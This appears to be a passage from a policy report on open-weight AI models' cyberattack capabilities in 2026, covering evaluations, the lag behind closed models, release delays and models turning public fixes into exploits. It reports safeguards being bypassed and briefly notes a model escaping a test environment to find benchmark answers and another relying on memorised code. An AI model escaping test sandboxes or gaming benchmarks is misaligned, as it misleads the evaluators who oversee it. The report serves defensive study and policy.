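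Filtering training data strictly enough to hinder attackers would also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's responders used GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in at their company, they needed a model that recognised attack commands. A model that had never seen such commands would not have refused to help, but it might have understood very little.

### Testing the most dangerous version

If anyone can retrain an open-weight model, tests of the original understate the risk. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI dealt with this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which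 are contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text.

The retrained models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" danger in its own risk framework. OpenAI published the weights partly because of this result. Testing retrained models has an advantage over testing a model's refusals, because it accounts for users who remove the refusals. Giving the models a web browser also accounts for users who look up what the model doesn't know.

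The test still measures only what one team managed with the methods and computing power of the time. The weights stay public, and two years later someone may find a better way to train them or connect them to better tools. OpenAI's conclusion also depended on o3 being fairly harmless. If a developer in late 2026 found its retrained model slightly weaker than the best closed models, that would be much less reassuring, because the companies behind those models restrict who may use them for hacking.

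Later developers have tested in different ways. Thinking Machines tested Inkling's practical skill as well as its knowledge. Moonshot published a comparison of K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered build. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent as released, but the unfiltered build suggests that it could reach 90.5 percent if somebody trained it further on security tasks. Z.ai had already trained GLM-5.3 in security before anyone outside the company had access to it, so an attacker would have had less to add.

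Developers also have to make sure that test scores reflect what a model can do. Constantin notes that in August 2026 Moonshot's K3 got out of a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Cheating like this makes a model look more capable than it is. Underestimating a model is worse for a release decision, because if testers fail to bring out an ability, the developer may unknowingly release a model that has it and cannot take the model back.

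### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release for GLM-5.3. When it announced the model in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Z.ai had deliberately developed this ability by training the model on security tasks. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, the model scored 84.5 percent, more than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

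In two weeks, partners can run the model on their own software before attackers can. They can also report faults that Z.ai's staff missed, while the company can still correct the model or cancel the release. Such a period is not very useful unless the developer is prepared to cancel, and publicly promising a release date makes that harder.

Two weeks is not enough time to repair much software. Larkspur's maintainers needed 46 days to publish a fix. If a partner had found the same flaw on the first day of Z.ai's delay, the weights would have been due about a month before the fix, and more than two months before the hospital installed its update. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, in projects that included the Linux kernel. Maintainers cannot deal with that many in two weeks. A developer could instead hold the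 weights until a condition is met, such as its partners' worst findings being fixed, but then the release would have to wait for the slowest software vendor.

Users could also remove any refusals or filters that Z.ai added in those two weeks. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro had a similar interval. Moonshot offered the model on its own service from 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Anyone could use the hosted model in the meantime, so defenders got no head start over attackers. Moonshot, however, had almost two weeks of ordinary use in which to notice a serious fault while it could still withdraw the model.

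### Who needs the weights?

None of these measures makes a capable model safe to publish, so the decision to publish depends partly on the benefits. Private hosting is the clearest benefit, as Hugging Face found after the break-in. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, and a software vendor may not want to share unreleased code.

Most organisations, however, cannot host the very largest models privately. At one byte per weight, a model of K3's size takes up about 2,800 gigabytes, roughly two and a half times the memory of the eight-H200 machine that could run GLM-5.2. Even at half a byte per weight, it would not fit on that machine. Larkspur's volunteers could not run it themselves, but they would still benefit from its publication, because independent inference providers could offer the model and no single company could then shut the volunteers out.

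Researchers also need weights, because they cannot study how well a model resists retraining unless they can retrain it. AISI says open models let many more people look for weaknesses. But this is a weaker argument for publishing the strongest current model, because O'Brien and colleagues used models far smaller than K3, and a developer could give a few research groups the weights of a stronger one under contract, although every extra copy increases the chance of a leak.

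Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their programs, including old, neglected systems, AsiaOne reports. Vetted programmes do leave gaps here, since an individual maintainer can apply only for the lowest level of Anthropic's programme. Z.ai addresses the problem differently, by letting open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their public code for bugs. This helps people who could never afford the hardware to run the model themselves, and it would work just as well if Z.ai did not release the weights.

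Saxe (2026) makes a broader case for release in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they ship it. Saxe therefore thinks the outcome depends on who adopts the new abilities and how fast, and wants American companies to publish open weights more aggressively. Saxe accepts that attackers can alter an open model until it is more useful to them than a closed one.

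The argument is strongest for new software from companies with the staff and money to check it. It is weaker for software already in use, such as the old Larkspur in the small clinic. A better tool for finding flaws makes that software safer only if someone installs the fixes, and an attacker with the same tool can exploit the flaws before that happens.

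## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, and what does the delay buy?

Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them before anyone can download a model that hacks equally well and run it without a provider's controls. Estimates from 2026 put this delay, called the capability lag, at roughly four to seven months. AISI calls it preparation time, because defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses. Its value depends on how much software people can repair and how many machines they can update in that time.

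### How testers measure the lag

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model and a series of older closed models the same tasks. They find the closed model whose score the open one matches and count the months between the two releases. If an open model released in June does as well as a closed model released in February, the lag is four months. The result depends on the tasks, and testers mostly use three types.

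A short skill task is a self-contained exercise, such as finding the flaw in a small program. AISI has 96 and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest require at least ten years' experience. The tasks are cheap to run, so testers can use many and repeat each one. But a model that does well on them may still be unable to carry out an attack with dozens of connected steps.

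An exploit benchmark gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how close it gets to a working exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives credit for 16 results, the most serious being the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. The model is in much the same position as an attacker who has just read about a new fix, although the benchmark covers only one piece of software.

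A cyber range is a simulated computer network that the model has to attack by itself. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Ranges are the most realistic of these tests because the model has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. They are also expensive, and testers usually rely on a handful, with about ten attempts at each.

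### GLM-5.2: four months or seven?

AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, after testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task.

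The estimate of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI trusts the skill tasks more than the ranges because it has many more skill tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get their best possible performance.

The estimate describes the best open models, and weaker ones can trail by more. V4-Pro was five months behind on the skill tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the strongest models at hacking. But on tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

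The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, reached a similar answer with a different method. It combines several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. This puts models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. An extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises an even chance to ten in eleven. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months.

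A four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI counts these among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available credit on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

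CAISI tested the closed models with their outer filters off, so the scores reflect more capability than an ordinary customer can get. GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals, which depended on wording. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

### Kimi K3 completes an attack

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an average of 76.2 percent for the American models, which the testers did not name. On average, those models managed to run code of their choice for 20 of the 41 flaws,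 while K3 did not manage it for any.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. But one of K3's ten runs completed the whole attack. No model had done this before Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two.

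Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, received Mythos Preview on 7 April. K3 was therefore little more than three months behind when measured by the first success on this range. It was further behind in reliability, because by July the best closed models completed the range six or seven times in ten. An attacker with many targets may need only one success, but each failed attempt on a real network also gives someone a chance to notice the attack.

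Irregular, a company whose hacking tests Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all used, also tested K3 on CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages without finishing. But K3 completed none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve open-ended research on real targets. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying reliable through long operations.

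### GLM-5.3 and its uneven scores

GLM-5.3 looked as strong as the best closed models on one test and much weaker on another. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures in August 2026. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In a timed exploit-building test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 therefore gained more from the extra four hours.

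The tie on CyberGym probably reflects the limits of the test more than the abilities of the models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, suspects in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that CyberGym is essentially saturated, with the best models scoring so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. CyberGym also requires a model only to crash a program, which is much easier than taking control of it. Anthropic had a similar problem in April, when no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. ExploitBench came out soon afterwards.

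ExploitBench does separate the models, but the scores also depend on who runs it and how.

| Source of the scores | Open-weight models | Closed models in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Opus 4.8: 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3: 32%; GLM-5.2: 24% | Leading American models: 76.2% on average |
| Z.ai, August 2026, as Baptista and Chen reported | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |

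Scores are safely comparable only within a row. Two government tests published about two weeks apart gave GLM-5.2 different scores, and Z.ai used its own set-up. Some of the apparent rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 may come from differences in testing. Z.ai also had a reason to make its new product look good.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of hacking. Anthropic's own tests followed on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that its results were close to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release less than six months earlier.

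Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The weakness matters mainly for people who use a hosted copy and cannot alter it, because they could misuse GLM-5.3 without the skill or hardware that retraining takes.

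Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits if customers and governments see open release as reckless. It also chose the techniques for the safeguard comparison. Its finding about GLM-5.3's ability is easier to trust, because CAISI, which sells no models, had already ranked it above every other open model.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, and found that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, since Mythos Preview was only four to five months older than GLM-5.3. The difference may be that Epoch counted back from the date of writing instead of from GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open model scored like the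 top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", and Mythos Preview had just come out six and a half months before that date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August would shorten the lag by about two months.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the company's best result for an open-weight model. That 23 percent is not directly comparable to the 29.2 percent that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, because Anthropic's figure is the share of all runs that succeeded. A model that completes a scenario once in ten attempts would get full credit for it by Irregular's measure but only a tenth by Anthropic's.

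Irregular also found a problem with tests of how well models find vulnerabilities. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had help from code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed. A real, undiscovered flaw has usually been in the program all along, so the model has no clean version to remember. Such tests may therefore overstate how well a model would find real flaws. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code in the same way.

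### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

On 8 December 2026 AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, although Moonshot had filtered K3.1 Pro's training data to limit its hacking ability. AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the Doing Life range, a small company network that follows basic security guidance, including live antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished in two of ten and averaged step 19. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and only one exposed website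 to attack. K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, though it got as far as step 21.

The hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate route for an attacker, and security reviewers had not found an accidental one. Neither model completed it in 12 attempts. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed it.

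The difference between three successes and two is too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better. If both models had the same one-in-four chance of finishing, their totals after ten attempts each would still differ about four times out of five. AISI accepts that it could have missed a modest difference in either direction. It also did not test exploit development, so K3.1 Pro may match Mythos 5 at working through a network but still trail it on tasks like ExploitBench's.

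Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per success. That is still far less than paying an expert for days of work.

None of AISI's ranges had defenders to investigate alerts, cut off a suspicious machine or change a stolen password, and the models were not penalised for being easy to detect. Both versions of Doing Life also contained a route that AISI had built in, and the networks included no cloud services. AISI says the two versions do not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network. They are better evidence about an organisation like the small clinic that uses Larkspur, the imaginary calendar component, because the clinic has no technical staff to notice an intruder.

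### A steady lag and a rising level of ability

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and K3.1 Pro in late October, about four and a half months later, so the lag stayed within AISI's July estimate. But open-weight models became much better at hacking over the same period. In June, the best one stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. In July, K3 completed it once. By November, an open-weight model could sometimes complete an attack on a network with stronger protection.

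Open-weight and closed models are both improving. If the lag between them stays at five months, people with downloaded models will always have the hacking ability that the best closed models had five months earlier. That ability will keep growing, so the clinic's old software will become easier to attack even though closed models remain ahead.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. In July, AISI did not know whether open models would match that jump after the usual delay. Judging by K3.1 Pro, they seem to have done so, at least for attacks on networks.

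For attackers, the lag may be shorter than these estimates. The testers compared open models with closed ones whose filters they had turned off. Few attackers can get Mythos 5 without its filters, so an open model may already be more useful to them.

Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag implies similar timing. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October 2026, so an open model that can complete Zero Energy would arrive in the first half of 2027. Fixing every known weakness would then no longer be enough to protect a network from a downloaded model, and its owners would depend more on people and software that detect an attack in progress.

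### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations entered in the public CVE catalogue also rose sharply. Epoch AI put it at 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw.

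It is less clear that defenders needed a restricted model for this. Epoch AI points out that the rise may largely reflect the money that companies suddenly spent on searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the claim suggests that attackers were less far behind at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

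Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. This helps maintainers, who often have more reports of flaws than time to check them. Mythos Preview can try to exploit a suspected flaw to confirm that it is real, which saves volunteers from spending time on something harmless.

Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a critical review by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability information. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

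The 217 repairs and the 10,000 flaws come from different counts, so the 2 percent that results from dividing them is not the share of flaws defenders repaired. Glasswing's total counts flaws its partners found, and a partner can repair a flaw in its own product without an entry in Anthropic's ledger. The ledger tracks flaws reported to maintainers, who may be a few volunteers outside the programme. It records a repair only after someone marks it, so a flaw that has been fixed can still be listed as open.

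In the ledger, 217 of the 5,083 flaws had been fixed, or about 4 percent. Even if the true share were several times higher, most of the reported flaws would still have been unfixed in November, after GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro became available to download.

### Is the lag long enough for repairs?

A delay of four to seven months gives defenders about 120 to 210 days to find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the fixes. Project Zero's 90-day disclosure window alone would take three quarters of the shorter period.

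The hospital updated on 20 June, 109 days after Larkspur's flaw was discovered on 3 March. With a four-month lag between closed and open-weight models, a defender would have had to find the flaw within 11 days of getting the new closed model for the hospital to update in time. With a seven-month lag, the defender would have had 101 days.

Larkspur's maintainers had only one report to handle. Suppose instead that a closed model finds several flaws on its first day, and the volunteers fix them one at a time, taking 46 days for each. The hospital again receives each fix 61 days after the maintainers finish it. One fix would reach the hospital within four months, and three within seven. Better searching for flaws would not raise either number, but money for maintainers, AI help with writing and testing fixes, or faster updates from the company that sells the scheduling product might.

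Large companies can do much better. A browser maker can pay engineers to work on many flaws at once, and most users' browsers update themselves. These fixes last, so a new open model that searches the same code should find fewer flaws than the first closed model did. When open models catch up, defenders lose the benefit of their head start only for flaws that nobody has fixed and machines that nobody has updated.

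AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre also advise organisations to use the time to improve their basic security. This doesn't require finding new flaws. A hospital, for example, can separate its scheduling system from its patient records without waiting for Larkspur's maintainers. Doing Life shows that basic measures may not stop a model when nobody is watching the network, but more thorough work stopped both K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 in Zero Energy.

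Faster repairs also carry a risk, because attackers can learn something about a flaw from every public fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the updates.

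## How does a published fix become usable by a model?

Attackers have learned about flaws from published fixes for decades, but the work used to be slow and few people could do it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. The security company Mandiant studied 25 n-days in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

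This delay protected people who updated slowly. In the example of Larkspur, the imaginary calendar component, the hospital installed its update 61 days after the maintainers published the corrected code. An attacker who needed 59 days to build an exploit would have had two days to use it on the hospital, while an attacker with a model that builds one in two days would have 59 days.

### What the public documents give away

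Larkspur's maintainers published both an advisory and the corrected code. Readers learn from the advisory that a flaw exists, which versions have it and how serious it is, but not where it is in the code. They can learn the location from the code change, which may come without any sign that it concerns security. Neither is an attack, but together they narrow a search through thousands of programs to a few lines of one. If the scheduling company also lists Larkspur among its product's components, anyone can connect the flaw to hospitals.

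Defenders need each of these documents, and none looks dangerous enough on its own to withhold, but nobody decides whether to publish the combination.

Someone still has to work out what the mistake was and whether an attacker could use it. This can take a person days of reading and testing, much of it unproductive. Few people have the skill, so many fixes never got that much attention from attackers. A capable model can do this work cheaply, so an attacker can use it to examine fixes that no expert would have thought worth the time.

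The scheduling company could also save work by using a model to understand the fix and adapt it to its own product. But understanding the fix probably took up a small part of the 49 days before the company shipped its update, because it also had to test the product and plan a release. The hospital then took another 12 days to install the update. A model that reads code quickly therefore shortens the attacker's work more than the defenders'.

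Some software makers have relied on this labour for protection. Mozilla puts security fixes for Firefox into its public source code before it ships the new version, and describes them there as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026). It also restricts access to the matching bug reports until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). An attacker therefore had to pick out the security fixes from all the other changes. Firefox 159 alone included 167 security fixes (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

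Mozilla is releasing more security fixes because it uses AI models itself to look for flaws. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that the Firefox team has released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Users benefit because one update installs all the fixes in it. But each fix also gives attackers a clue, and they may need only one or two that lead to an exploitable flaw.

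### An early test on 15 known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a public description helps a model exploit a one-day, another name for an n-day. They collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper, and recreated the vulnerable systems in an isolated environment. Eight of the flaws were of high or critical severity. The attacker was an agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser and act on the results. Building it took only 91 lines of code.

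With the CVE description, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87 percent. Without the description, it exploited one, or 7 percent. The 87 percent is the share of flaws for which at least one of five attempts worked. A single attempt succeeded only 40 percent of the time. Later accounts sometimes give the 87 percent without mentioning the five attempts, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) does in a summary.

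The description helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them, because it indicated which type of attack to use. Without it, the agent still correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but could exploit only one of those five. Fang and colleagues observed that it tended to settle on one type of attack and try variations of it without going back to consider others.

Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them, so it was not simply repeating what it had learned in training. However, it could search the web, so it may have found other people's accounts of some flaws. The sample was also small, and many of the flaws were in websites, which are usually easier targets than a modern browser. A successful exploit cost $8.80 on average, compared with the $25 that Fang and colleagues estimated for half an hour of an expert's time.

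Much of this is now out of date. The study also tested eight open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, and none exploited any of the flaws. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Models also rely less on descriptions of flaws than they did. The 2026 survey mentions a follow-up study in which teams of agents exploited unpublished flaws.

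A rumour about a flaw may sometimes be enough for a model to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found a flaw when the maintainer knew only roughly what it was about. An attacker could have done the same well before the public fix. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how often a rumour would be enough.

### Closed models and single fixes

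In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more demanding test. They gave six Claude models 18 security fixes that Mozilla had published for one part of Firefox. For each fix, a model received the changed code and Mozilla's severity rating, but not the advisory or the restricted bug report. It had no internet access, so it could not look up anyone else's work.

Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 flaws. Three of the other models managed one or two each, and the rest managed none. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Fixes had taken much longer to reach Firefox users, with a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public code and the release that contained it.

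Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month's fixes into working exploits in an afternoon. This goes further than their results, since the best model took about 12 hours and failed on more than half of the Firefox fixes. The test was also easier than a real attack because the models knew that every change they received was a security fix, and they attacked one part of Firefox on its own instead of the whole browser. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards on its public models for the test.

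### Six versions of Firefox

In an October 2026 experiment, Epoch AI used a model that anyone can download to attack the whole browser. The researchers set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, simple tools and only the information that was public on the day Mozilla released that version, including fixes that Mozilla had already added to its source code but would not ship until a later release. The model had up to 48 hours.

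According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 received one opening instruction and no further help. It had to identify which changes mattered for security and choose which flaws to use. The goal was a web page that would take a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without any further action. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a person logged in to a website.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing per version. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment.

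With six versions in 40 days, each was current for just under a week. An exploit that took two days to build would have worked on fully updated browsers for four or five more days, and longer on browsers whose owners delayed the next update. If every attempt succeeded, building an exploit for each weekly release would cost an attacker about $52,000 a year.

The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, so the providers could have stopped them, but none did. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, but they say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

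A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on computing for that as well.

### How much came from the fixes?

Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker who gets through one usually needs a different flaw to get through the next. In its attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 got part of the way through these layers using a flaw that Mozilla had already fixed in its public code. To reach the visitor's files, it also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which, according to KIberblick, it found again by itself in every attempt.

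Reading fixes was therefore not enough against these versions. Ament and colleagues mention the extra flaw only for the most recent versions, so public fixes may have been enough against earlier ones. They reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, days before Epoch AI published its results. The researchers expect the repair to make similar attacks substantially harder, but did not establish whether GLM-5.3 could still compromise Firefox 159.

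This makes the experiment weaker evidence about published fixes and stronger evidence about what the model can do. A commenter on Epoch AI's article argued that the important ability was to hold on to a partial attack, work out why it had stalled and look for the missing piece. Mozilla could not remove that ability by changing how it publishes fixes. Although Mozilla's staff had been searching Firefox with the best closed models since February, an open-weight model still found a useful flaw they had not repaired.

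Separately, Antipov reports that Mozilla had seen signs that GLM-5.3 could use some of the fixes for flaws that stronger models had found. Mozilla now ships updates weekly and plans to change how it times its fixes.

A real attacker would probably spend between $1,000 and $100,000 to get a first success. The lower figure excludes the work of building a set-up in which the model could make progress. The higher figure includes false starts and the cost of recreating what was public on past dates, a step that someone attacking the current version of Firefox could skip. The researchers also used their own expertise, so the comparison with an unsophisticated hacker holds only once somebody has built the set-up. But a criminal group could afford even the higher figure, and could reuse the set-up or sell it to less skilled people.

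The failure against Chrome is harder to interpret. Ament and colleagues do not take it as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better instructions or a more capable open model, possibly Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, on similar budgets, GLM-5.3 succeeded six times against the other browser and never against Chrome. Its score on ExploitBench, which covers only one part of Chrome, evidently did not translate into a complete attack on the browser. An attacker with GLM-5.3 cannot assume that every program with public fixes will yield an exploit.

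### From an exploit to an attack

Building a working exploit is only one stage of a real attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, all of which take time and money. Someone with Epoch AI's web page would have to persuade people still running a vulnerable version of Firefox to open it. Firefox downloads updates automatically, so there would be fewer such people every day.

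However, writing the exploit used to be the stage that depended most on scarce experts, so an easier way to do it matters. Attackers who already know how to send convincing emails or take over a popular website could now add an exploit they could not have written themselves. In November 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had found a tool built to write exploits from patches.

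Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall. Epoch AI's Mantell and Stewart present the result as evidence that advanced hacking ability is spreading, and they expect more attacks of this kind as open models improve. Their reading is reasonable because Anthropic had reported the ability to exploit single Firefox fixes less than five months earlier, mainly in a model that it gave only to selected defenders.

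### When the source code is secret

Firefox is open source, so anyone can read its fixes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether keeping source code secret is safer, using 21 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in Windows in January and February 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended. The models received the program before and after the repair, Microsoft's public advisory, and code that ordinary software had reconstructed from the program, which lacks the names and structure that make source code readable.

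| Result | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, public source code: flaws triggered | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows, secret source code: flaws triggered | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Triggering a flaw means making the program fail in the way the fix was meant to prevent. This proves that the model has found the right mistake, but an attacker cannot do much with the failure alone. Both models triggered a larger share of the Windows flaws than of the Firefox ones, so not having the Windows source code did not stop them from finding the mistakes. The comparison is inexact because the flaws were of different kinds and the models had an advisory only for Windows.

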